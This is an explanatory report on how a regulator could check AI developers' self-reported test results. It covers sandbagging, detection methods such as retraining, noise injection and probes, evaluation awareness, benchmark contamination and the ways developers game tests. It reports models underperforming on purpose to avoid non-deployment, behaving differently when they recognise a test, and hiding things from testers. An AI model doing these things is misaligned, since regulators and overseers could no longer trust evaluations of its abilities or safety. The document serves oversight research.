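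DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about which tests to count. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on CAISI's unpublished software benchmark, and 46% to Opus's 63% on a set of abstract puzzles, also unpublished. DeepSeek's report included neither test. CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, which makes its choice more trustworthy, though a developer may also have good reasons for the tests it picks. An approval regulator can avoid this disagreement by deciding which tests every report must cover.

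Picking the best of several runs is harder to notice. Suppose Larkfield's model has a true compliance rate of 1%, and Larkfield runs the 2,000-request test ten times but reports only the best run. An average run would show 20 compliances. The best of ten would typically show around 13, and would be low enough to pass about one time in three. A rerun that found 20 wouldn't make a reported 13 look suspicious.

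If Larkfield reported its best run for every test, nearly all of the regulator's reruns would turn out a little worse than the reported results. The regulator can catch this by looking at all its reruns together, because with honest reporting, ten reruns would all turn out worse only about once in 1,000 times.

Epoch AI compared eight companies' stated scores on GPQA Diamond with its own measurements and found no significant difference for any of them. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. That seems right for large exaggerations, but each comparison could miss a gap smaller than about four to six percentage points. Seven of the scores came from the developers themselves, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. If there were no bias, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a small bias. Developers may report their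 better runs, or they may know best how to run their own models.

### False reports

A report is false if it describes a test that didn't happen, gives a different number from the one measured, or attributes one model's result to another. In 2025 Meta denied claims that it had boosted its Llama 4 model's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Forlini writes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

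Epoch's comparison of eight models included Llama 4 Maverick, a model from the same family. Meta reported a score of 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%, a difference of one standard error. A regulator that reran only this test would have had no reason to suspect Meta.

### Investigating a gap

When the regulator finds 30 compliances and Larkfield reported 10, it should assume at first that somebody made a mistake. It can look for the cause in this order:

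1. Check that the hash of the weights and all the settings match the manifest.
2. Grade Larkfield's raw outputs again. If the regulator also counts about 30 there, the two sides are scoring differently. If it counts 10, the model really did answer differently in the two runs.
3. Repeat the test with Larkfield's exact set-up, then change one thing at a time, such as the tools or the computing time, until the gap appears.
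4. Give Larkfield the results and ask for a written explanation.

The regulator should use Larkfield's own questions for as much of this as possible, so that it doesn't have to reveal its secret ones.

American fuel-economy law already has a procedure for disputes over a manufacturer's test results, set out in *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The EPA compares its own test of a car with the manufacturer's figure. If they disagree, it tests the car again, up to four times in all. If one of its tests agrees with the manufacturer's figure, or two of its tests agree with each other, the EPA uses its own measurements. If no results agree after four tests, it rejects the data for that vehicle.

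If a manufacturer's figures correlate too poorly with the agency's, the agency may even reject all of that manufacturer's fuel-economy data until the cause is known and the manufacturer has shown that the data are valid. The agency doesn't have to prove fraud. The same rule would suit AI, because Larkfield knows far more than the regulator about how it got its results. The delay would also give Larkfield a strong reason to find the cause quickly.

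To accuse Larkfield of lying, the regulator would need evidence beyond the gap itself that somebody there knew the figure was wrong, such as a log in which the original test ended at 30. It should have that evidence before it considers a penalty.

If the two sides can't agree on whose test is wrong, a third laboratory could repeat the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something similar for the June executive order, under which the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Federally funded research centres would assess the models, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and several already have secure facilities. An extra assessor would take time and money, as the paper acknowledges, so it might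 be sensible to use one only for disputed results.

### What a rerun can't check

Many statements in a self-report aren't test results. Larkfield might state that it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, that no serious incident occurred during development, or that its staff can shut down a misused account within an hour. Running the model again would do little to confirm any of these.

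If a developer trained its model on a test, rerunning that test would reproduce the inflated score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can access the questions and solutions for all but 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases from its own testing in which models had made up information or hidden things from testers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A regulator could have rerun the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch announcements and confirmed every score without learning about these cases.

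The regulator needs evidence from inside the company to check such claims. It could search the training data for the biology papers and for test questions. Records of computing use could show that Larkfield ran a test ten times when its report mentions only one run. For the claim about misused accounts, inspectors could visit without notice, set up an account that simulates misuse and time the response. They could also interview engineers separately and compare their answers. Evaluators embedded in the company could do much of this continuously.

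*Certified Safe* recommends that the regulator observe some of the developer's experiments as they happen and inspect the sites where training and testing take place. The FAA has a procedure for witnessing tests in aviation. The manufacturer first submits a test plan with pass criteria. An authorised witness then checks that the manufacturer follows the plan and signs a record of the results. This makes it hard for the manufacturer to quietly rerun a witnessed test until it passes.

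All this evidence can have gaps, because engineers can edit logs and inspectors may not know what to ask for. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about a change to the 737 MAX's flight-control system. That system had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The evidence in the case included the pilots' internal messages, which no test flight would have produced.

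Employees are often the only people who know that a report is false or leaves something out. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the industry. This protection is cheap compared with inspections, but the regulator can't count on whistleblowers because it can't know whether any will come forward.

### Signed, machine-readable reports

A self-report written as an ordinary document is slow to check. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers describe their systems in a standard machine-readable format, with a version number for each revision. It cites the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components that became common after the US government began to require it from its suppliers. The proposed format covers bias, energy use and the sources of training data, so a regulator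 of frontier models would have to add fields for dangerous abilities and for everything needed to rerun a test.

With such a format, a program could flag missing fields, check that the number of raw outputs matches the number of attempts, draw the random sample, and list every figure that changed since the last version. Such a list would have helped with GPT-6 Astra, whose changes Forlini had to trace partly through archived copies of a web page.

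Larkfield can sign the report with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature doesn't show that the report is true. If Larkfield measured 30 compliances and signed a report that gives 10, the signature would still be valid.

A signature is still useful because Larkfield can't later deny the report or quietly replace it. The FAA gets a similar benefit by requiring applicants to submit a written statement that their design complies with the rules. A federal regulation against false records applies to that statement.

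The signature is more useful to the regulator if Larkfield includes a hash of all its raw outputs in the signed report. Larkfield then can't change the outputs undetected after it learns which results the regulator has chosen, because they would no longer match the hash. It could still invent outputs before signing. Sealed hardware would make that harder, as long as nobody had broken its security. Even then, Larkfield could run the test ten times and submit the attestation from its best run, unless the hardware also kept a count of runs that Larkfield couldn't reset.

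## Finding abilities that a model does not show

Larkfield's 1% rule concerns which requests its model will carry out. For the most serious harms, the regulator also needs to know what the model can do, because someone who jailbreaks the model or steals its weights can get past its refusals. Suppose a second rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 20 of the regulator's 100 tasks in building cyberattacks, and Larkfield's model solves 6.

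The model may be bad at this work. The testers may have given it poor instructions or left out a tool it needed. Or the model may be hiding the ability, either because Larkfield trained it to do badly on such tests or because the model is doing badly on purpose. Testers call either kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

A high test score shows that a model has an ability, but a model with a low score may have it too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, as a French dictionary would in a translation test. Testers can't try every prompt, so they can't prove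 that a model lacks an ability. They can try hard to draw the ability out, which is called elicitation, and if they fail, the model is less likely to have it.

### Prompts, tools and more attempts

The testers should start with the records of the 94 failures. If the model often ran out of time or kept calling a program that wasn't installed, the set-up is probably the cause. They can then improve the instructions, add worked examples, supply better tools and allow more time. Tools alone can make a large difference, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. The testers don't need the weights for any of this, but they do need the helpful-only version, because a refusal would count as a failure.

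Choosing the best of many prompts inflates the score through luck, just as reporting the best of several runs does. Testers can avoid this by using half of the tasks to choose the prompt and the other half to measure its score.

More attempts help on some tasks and not on others. If Larkfield's model has a 6% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 71 of the 100 at least once in 20 attempts. If it solves the same 6 tasks every time and no others, it will still solve only 6. The testers therefore need to record results for each task. Repeated attempts matter most when a user can tell which one worked. A criminal can check whether an attack program runs, but can't easily check 20 sets of instructions for growing a pathogen.

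### Models that hold back

Better prompts may not help if the model is withholding an ability. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) was the first formal study of this problem. It showed that people could prompt or retrain models to do badly on particular tests while keeping their general performance, according to *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of the set-ups, in which a model had instructions to answer wrongly if a correct answer might be dangerous. The model readily gave the right answers under control instructions, so it knew them. A good score in mathematics therefore does not guarantee that a low score in hacking reflects the model's actual ability.

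*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which nobody told the model to fail. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

These situations were contrived. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that models could sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. Models have improved a great deal since the summary came out in January. But a regulator has a more immediate reason to worry about developers than about models, because developers gain directly if a dangerous ability goes unnoticed.

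An honest developer can also submit a model with a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it. Larkfield might sincerely report that its model has no knowledge of pathogens, even though a little retraining would bring that knowledge back.

To test detection methods, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. Many use password-locked models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a weaker model. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability exists, while the testers have to find the ability without it.

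### Training on correct examples

A tester can retrain a copy of the model on a few correct solutions and then test it again. A large gain suggests that the model already had the ability, because so few examples should teach little to a model that lacks it but may be enough to bring out an ability already in the weights.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on password-locked models with about 7 billion weights. The models had hidden abilities in writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

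The examples have to be good. When they came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models recovered less of their ability, however many examples were used. This is a problem for dangerous abilities because an expert would have to write a working cyberattack or a correct procedure for culturing a pathogen, and the regulator would then have to guard it. If the model is better than the experts, nobody can write good enough examples.

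The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the tester scores the model's own attempts and trains it to repeat the best ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often recovered most of the hidden ability, provided that the model's first attempts were good enough to give the tester something to reward.

Both methods need permission to retrain the model, which a tester with the weights has automatically. They don't show what the model could do with better tools, or what it could learn from a very large amount of further training.

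### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed making small random changes to the model's weights, a method that needs no correct examples. These changes normally make a model perform worse. But if the model is sandbagging, they may disrupt whatever is suppressing the ability before they do much damage to the ability itself, and the model's score may rise.

The tester measures the model's ordinary score, then adds random numbers to the weights, starting with very small ones and increasing them in 100 steps, and tests the model at each step. The tester runs through these steps five times, using different random numbers each time, and divides the highest score from any run by the ordinary score. The tester needs to be able to alter the weights but not to read them.

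This ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models that weren't sandbagging and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that were. A simple classifier given only the ratio labelled 96.2% of cases correctly, including on models that weren't in its training data. The method also worked on Mistral Large, which was instructed to do its best but was also given a note saying that a high score in mathematics would prevent its deployment. Its ratio was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note said that a low score would prevent deployment.

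An accuracy of 96.2% is less impressive when few models sandbag. If one in 20 submitted models sandbagged, and the classifier were equally accurate on models that sandbag and models that don't, about 43% of its alarms would be false.

The method also works better for high scores than for low ones. A model with a true success rate of 5% will, by luck, solve 10 or more tasks out of 100 in about 3% of runs. Over hundreds of runs, its best score could easily be double its ordinary one without any sandbagging. Larkfield's 6% is similarly low, so the regulator would need far more than 100 tasks to use the method.

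### The British auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, ran a harder test of these methods. A red team prepared five models, two password-locked and three honest. Some also had harmless odd habits intended to confuse the testers. A blue team of three or four people received the weights and had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without retraining and 80 more for a second phase with retraining.

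| Model | What it was | Verdict without retraining | Verdict with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Withheld ability on many kinds of task | Honest (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Withheld ability only on hacking tasks with tools | Sandbagging (right) | Not sandbagging (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | Sandbagging (wrong) | Not sandbagging (right) |
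| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The rules may have made the team look worse than it was, because it could win only by giving at least 90% credence that each sandbagger was sandbagging, which rewarded exaggerated confidence. In an easier trial game, it caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

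Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model, so reading the models' answers didn't expose it. Reading them also cast suspicion on honest models. For example, an AI agent that helped read the records took Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a sign of careful calibration.

Prompting was no better. The blue team compared many prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising gains. Cedar gained less than some honest models. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking tasks, which helped the team flag it, but honest models gained as much.

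Training on one correct example worked best, bringing out the full ability of both sandbaggers on the tasks where they had been holding back. But the blue team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks, so it missed Oak in the second phase. The researchers later found that a single example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

The example sometimes had to come from the same type of task as the ability being tested. Training Cedar on one type of task usually improved its scores on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had found more encouraging results when they trained on one part of a subject and tested on another. A regulator should plan for cases where training does not carry over, and retrain separately for each dangerous ability. Training the models not to refuse, which had exposed hidden abilities in earlier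 studies, produced no gains here.

Honest models also sometimes improved after training. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points, and the blue team's honest comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Even Oak's gain was misleading. The password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the other 22 points must have come from something other than removing the lock.

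Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If the regulator can retrain a copy of Larkfield's model, it can use the new score without knowing why the original scored 6. If the copy solves 25 tasks, the model needs the extra safeguards, whether or not Larkfield cheated. If Larkfield offers no retraining service and guards its weights well, it could reasonably object that its customers will never have the retrained version. But anyone who stole the weights could do the same retraining cheaply.

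Noise was much less useful in this game than in the earlier study. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't, too small a difference to identify individual cases. The researchers tried the noise method only after the game, when they already knew which models were which.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to hold back. That model could perform well during training to avoid being changed, then underperform elsewhere. But it might also be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the plan. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate how often any of these methods would fail, because they had only ten models and one blue team across both games.

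### Activations, direct questions and predicted scores

A tester with the weights can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In the auditing game, probes for deception gave consistently high readings on Cedar and were probably the best method of the first phase. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how sandbagging works inside some test models. It warns that this account could help an auditor bring out a withheld ability or help a bad actor make one harder to find.

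Testers can also ask the model whether it is sandbagging. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked five ordinary models 11 such questions. Three answered every question correctly, but Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 6, so a confession alone is weak evidence. In the auditing game, the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the honest models.

Another approach tests whether a model is willing to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses harmless data-analysis questions but tells the model that a high score will lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. If the model then does worse than it can, it is willing to sandbag under some conditions, but this doesn't show that it sandbagged on the regulator's test.

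The regulator can also compare Larkfield's score with a prediction, without needing the weights. It would plot several dozen models' hacking scores against their scores in ordinary programming and fit a curve. If models as good at programming as Larkfield's usually solve 30 to 45 of the hacking tasks, a score of 6 is suspicious. There could be an innocent explanation, such as training data with the hacking material removed, but Larkfield should be able to document it.

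A prediction works best when a model withholds one narrow ability, because a model that holds back in every subject leaves no gap between its scores. The regulator could instead predict such a model's ability from its size or the computing power used in training, but that prediction can be wrong. The blue team wrongly suspected Yew, a small model padded to look larger, because they expected it to perform better.

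Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that probes flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly retrained models, and that comparing a model's scores with the pattern expected of a weaker model missed a real sandbagger. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in the position of a model's multiple-choice answers, but advises against relying on these patterns alone.

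### When a model recognises a test

A model can hold back in tests but not in real use only if it can detect some difference between them. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. It also affects tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a test might be more careful than usual to refuse dangerous requests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family scored highest, and all of these models are now several versions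 old.

Li and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found figures of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Those figures aren't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' own, because the records and questions differ. They also found that their results depend partly on which model wrote the records of real use.

These studies ask the model to look for signs of a test, which it may not do on its own. Other evidence comes from the text that a model writes while working. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in 2025, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in one set of experiments. A model can notice a test without mentioning it,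 so models may notice tests more often than these figures show. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), UK AISI found in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before.

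A safety test can make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. Perhaps models do worse in tests because they misunderstand what the testers want.

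In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post from the same month, peralice (2026) reports a larger effect. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without that statement and 53% with it. peralice describes the post as very tentative, and the figures come from one task. The figures may not conflict with OpenAI's result, since the added statement also hinted at what the test measured.

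The effect on a verdict could be large. Suppose Larkfield's model complies with 3% of dangerous requests in real use, but recognises 80% of the regulator's requests as tests and refuses all of those. Its measured rate would be 0.6%. In a test of 2,000 requests, it would comply about 12 times, which is the most the regulator allows, so it would pass more than half the time. A larger test would increase its chance of passing. With 10,000 requests, it would comply about 60 times against a limit of 83, so it would almost always pass.

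The regulator can reduce the problem by making the test look more like real use, for example by drawing requests from records of what people ask. It can then mix its test records with real ones and ask the model to tell them apart, as Li and colleagues did. If the model can't, the regulator has some reason to trust the test result, although a sandbagging model might give false answers here too. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how well the model tells the records apart alongside every safety test.

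A tester with the weights can also alter the model's activations. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found and altered activations linked to evaluation awareness, which changed how the models behaved in safety tests. The regulator could run Larkfield's test with and without this change. If the model complied with 0.6% of requests normally and 3% with the change, the regulator shouldn't rely on the lower figure. It would first need to check the effect on other models, since altering activations can also damage a model's ability to refuse.

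Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* instead tests whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and get around oversight. A model that fails both kinds of test is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully, so testers can put more trust in its other results. This argument is good for weak models but harder to make for today's best ones. A model able to sandbag could also fail these tests on purpose.

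### How much a low score is worth

How confident the regulator can be in Larkfield's score of 6 depends on what it has tried.

| Effort behind the low score | Access needed | What the score supports | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task with ordinary prompts | Black-box | Casual users will usually fail | Anything that better prompts or tools would bring out |
| The best prompts and tools found, with many attempts | Black-box, to a version that doesn't refuse | Users with similar skill, time and money will probably fail | Abilities that the model withholds |
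| Predicted scores, probes and noise, with no alarm | Weights, except for predicted scores | Slightly more confidence that the model isn't sandbagging | Sandbagging across many subjects, or by a well-disguised model |
| Retraining on good examples of the same kind of task | Permission to retrain | The model probably has no hidden ability that a thief could cheaply unlock | Abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the examples, and models that resist training |

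Thorough prompting may be enough when the potential harm is moderate, but the regulator should not accept a low score on an ability that could kill many people without retraining the model. The blue team missed Oak because it didn't get round to the one relevant kind of task, so the regulator should schedule time for retraining in advance.

None of these levels has a known error rate, but the regulator could start to measure how often its own testers are wrong. Another team could prepare models with hidden abilities and mix them with models that have none, without telling the testers which are which. If the testers found the hidden ability in 59 out of 59 such models, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of models of that kind. The regulator could also count how often the testers wrongly report a hidden ability in the other models. The testers could still miss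 a model that had learned to hide its abilities in a new way.

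## Ways developers might game the test

A developer can also mislead the regulator with a model that shows its full abilities in testing. Larkfield could keep its most dangerous model out of the test, submit a safer version than the one it plans to sell, or train the model on the test questions. Researchers have found that some models tested on public benchmarks were specially tuned versions and that others had been trained on the questions. Companies don't need to pass those benchmarks to sell a model, and some of the training was probably accidental, so these cases aren't evidence that anyone has cheated a regulator. The best-known example of a company doing that comes from the car industry.

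| Stage | Method | Sign | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Keeping a model internal | Staff use a stronger model than any submitted | Tests before internal use | More tests and slower research |
| Before submission | Staying just under a threshold | Many models just below the limit | A power to call in any capable model | Less certainty for small developers |
| Before submission | Dividing a system into parts | Customers nearly always combine the parts | Tests of common combinations | Many combinations to test |
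| Before submission | Releasing elsewhere first | A foreign launch without a submission | Rules that follow the developer, and deals with other regulators | Slow negotiations |
| In the submission | A special variant | Different style or scores from the product | Submission of the final product | Late changes delay the launch |
| In the submission | Leaving out tools | Code or advertising mentions missing tools | Tests with the regulator's own tools | Building tools and retesting |
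| In the test | Training on the questions | Lower scores on new questions | New secret questions | Expert writers for every round |
| In the test | Narrow fixes | Failures on reworded questions | Rewording, and secrecy about failed items | Developers find it harder to fix faults |
| In the test | Behaving differently when tested | Worse results in realistic conditions | Tests that resemble real use | Time and realistic material |

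### Keeping a model out of the test

A law that covers only public release leaves out the models a company keeps for itself. Larkfield's staff could use such a model to write code or train its successor. Fewer people would have access to it, but someone could still steal its weights, and it could still do harm as an agent, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require tests before internal use. The regulator could find unreported models by comparing records of computing use with the list of submissions, or through evaluators inside the company. But testing all of a developer's many experimental versions would stall its research. A reasonable compromise would be to require a test when a model first gets access to the company's own systems.

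Developers could also avoid the test by keeping a model's training just below the legal threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5% fewer would be exempt, although it would be almost as capable. If ten new models fell just below the limit and none just above it, the limit would probably be influencing their size. The regulator could close this gap if it had the power to require testing of any model that does well on a short screening test, however few operations were used to train it. Small developers would then find it harder to predict whether the law covers them.

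A system can also fall below a threshold if the developer sells it in parts. Suppose Larkfield's full system solves 25 of the regulator's 100 cyberattack tasks, which is above the threshold of 20 for extra safeguards, but its two components solve fewer than 20 each. Customers who connect the components would have the full ability without the safeguards. Developers can have ordinary engineering reasons to split a system, so the regulator shouldn't treat it as proof of bad faith. The regulator should test parts together if customers usually buy them together, but testing every combination would be impractical because ten products already make 45 pairs.

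Larkfield could avoid the test by releasing its model first in a country that doesn't require one. Under the EU's old car approval rules, only the country that had approved a car could order a recall, according to *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*. That similarly gave carmakers a reason to seek approval from a lenient authority. If Larkfield sold access through its own servers, an American regulator could still block the service at home. If it published the weights, anyone could download them and no regulator could get them back. A law can deal with this by covering every release by a domestic developer, wherever it happens, but foreign developers would remain outside it and some domestic ones might move abroad.

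### Submitting a special version

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The experimental version reached second place, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it was tuned for conversation and wasn't the version that people could use.

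LMArena, which runs the site, then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and announced that it was updating its own rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by calling the high-scoring version experimental, but that version's score gave little information about the model Meta released.

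Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025. To see how much luck could add, they entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical models would typically score about 20 points above their average by chance alone.

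Many of these researchers work for Cohere, which had models on the site. They disclose this, and their test with identical models is easy to repeat. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. A regulator can treat private versions as repeated submissions and set one limit on the risk of false approval across all of them.

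Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, gave companies the requests that visitors sent to their models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, replacing 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Chatbot Arena data raised its share of wins on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer that recorded a regulator's questions could gain a similar advantage by training on them.

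The main defence against special versions is to require developers to submit the model they will sell. American car regulation has a similar rule. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to manufacturers, Bunker (2015) reminded them that they must supply production vehicles for testing on request. Larkfield would have to finish its model before the test, and any late change might delay the launch. The regulator would still need to check later that customers get the same file.

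A submission can also be misleading because something is missing. If Larkfield submits its model without a web browser and adds one at launch, the regulator will have tested a weaker system. Signs of this would include instructions that refer to a missing tool and advertisements that promise it. The regulator could limit its approval to the tools on the manifest and supply good tools for the model to use during the test. It would then have to maintain the tools it supplies and retest the model when Larkfield adds an important new tool to the product.

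### Training on the questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI published the set in 2024 but has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the hidden tests are faulty and that models have seen some of the answers.

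Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working corrections. OpenAI also used one model to question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the human programmer's correction or exact details of the description. Gemini reproduced both for one task when given only its identification number.

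Memory helped models more on the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. A regulator could use this effect to detect leaks by including a few questions whose expected answers contain an arbitrary detail. A model that supplies the detail has probably seen the answer. Such questions are easy to write, but they detect a leak only if they were part of it.

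This doesn't mean anyone cheated, because the tasks come from 12 public software projects and developers have ordinary reasons to train on that code. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much memorization raised the models' scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Some models can recite much of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which have had only the first stage of training and tend to continue any pattern they are given. After answering one question from HumanEval, a coding test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their official solutions, including a spelling mistake. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

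When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last among the four. The adjusted score is at best a rough guide, because it gives no credit for recited questions that the model could have solved anyway and full credit for any it had memorised but didn't recite.

The same study found signs of memorization in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests checked that each of the four voices stayed within a set range. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges, although the instructions contained none of them. During normal work, its output included hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A regulator could try both methods on its own secret questions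 to check whether they have leaked.

Developers often try to remove test questions from their training data. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, discussions and pieces of solutions. Larkfield's statement that it deleted the questions would therefore be weak evidence that its model had not learned the answers.

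Training on similar questions isn't always a problem. If Larkfield trains its model on thousands of dangerous requests and the model becomes better at refusing all such requests, the regulator has got what it wanted. It is a problem if the model learns to refuse the 30 requests it failed last time but still complies when someone rewords them. The regulator can make such narrow fixes harder by describing the failures in general terms and keeping the failed requests secret, but this also makes it harder for an honest developer to repair the fault or dispute the result.

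### Comparing old questions with new ones

A regulator can measure how much a model relies on familiar questions by giving it new or reworded ones. MaxxBench does this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

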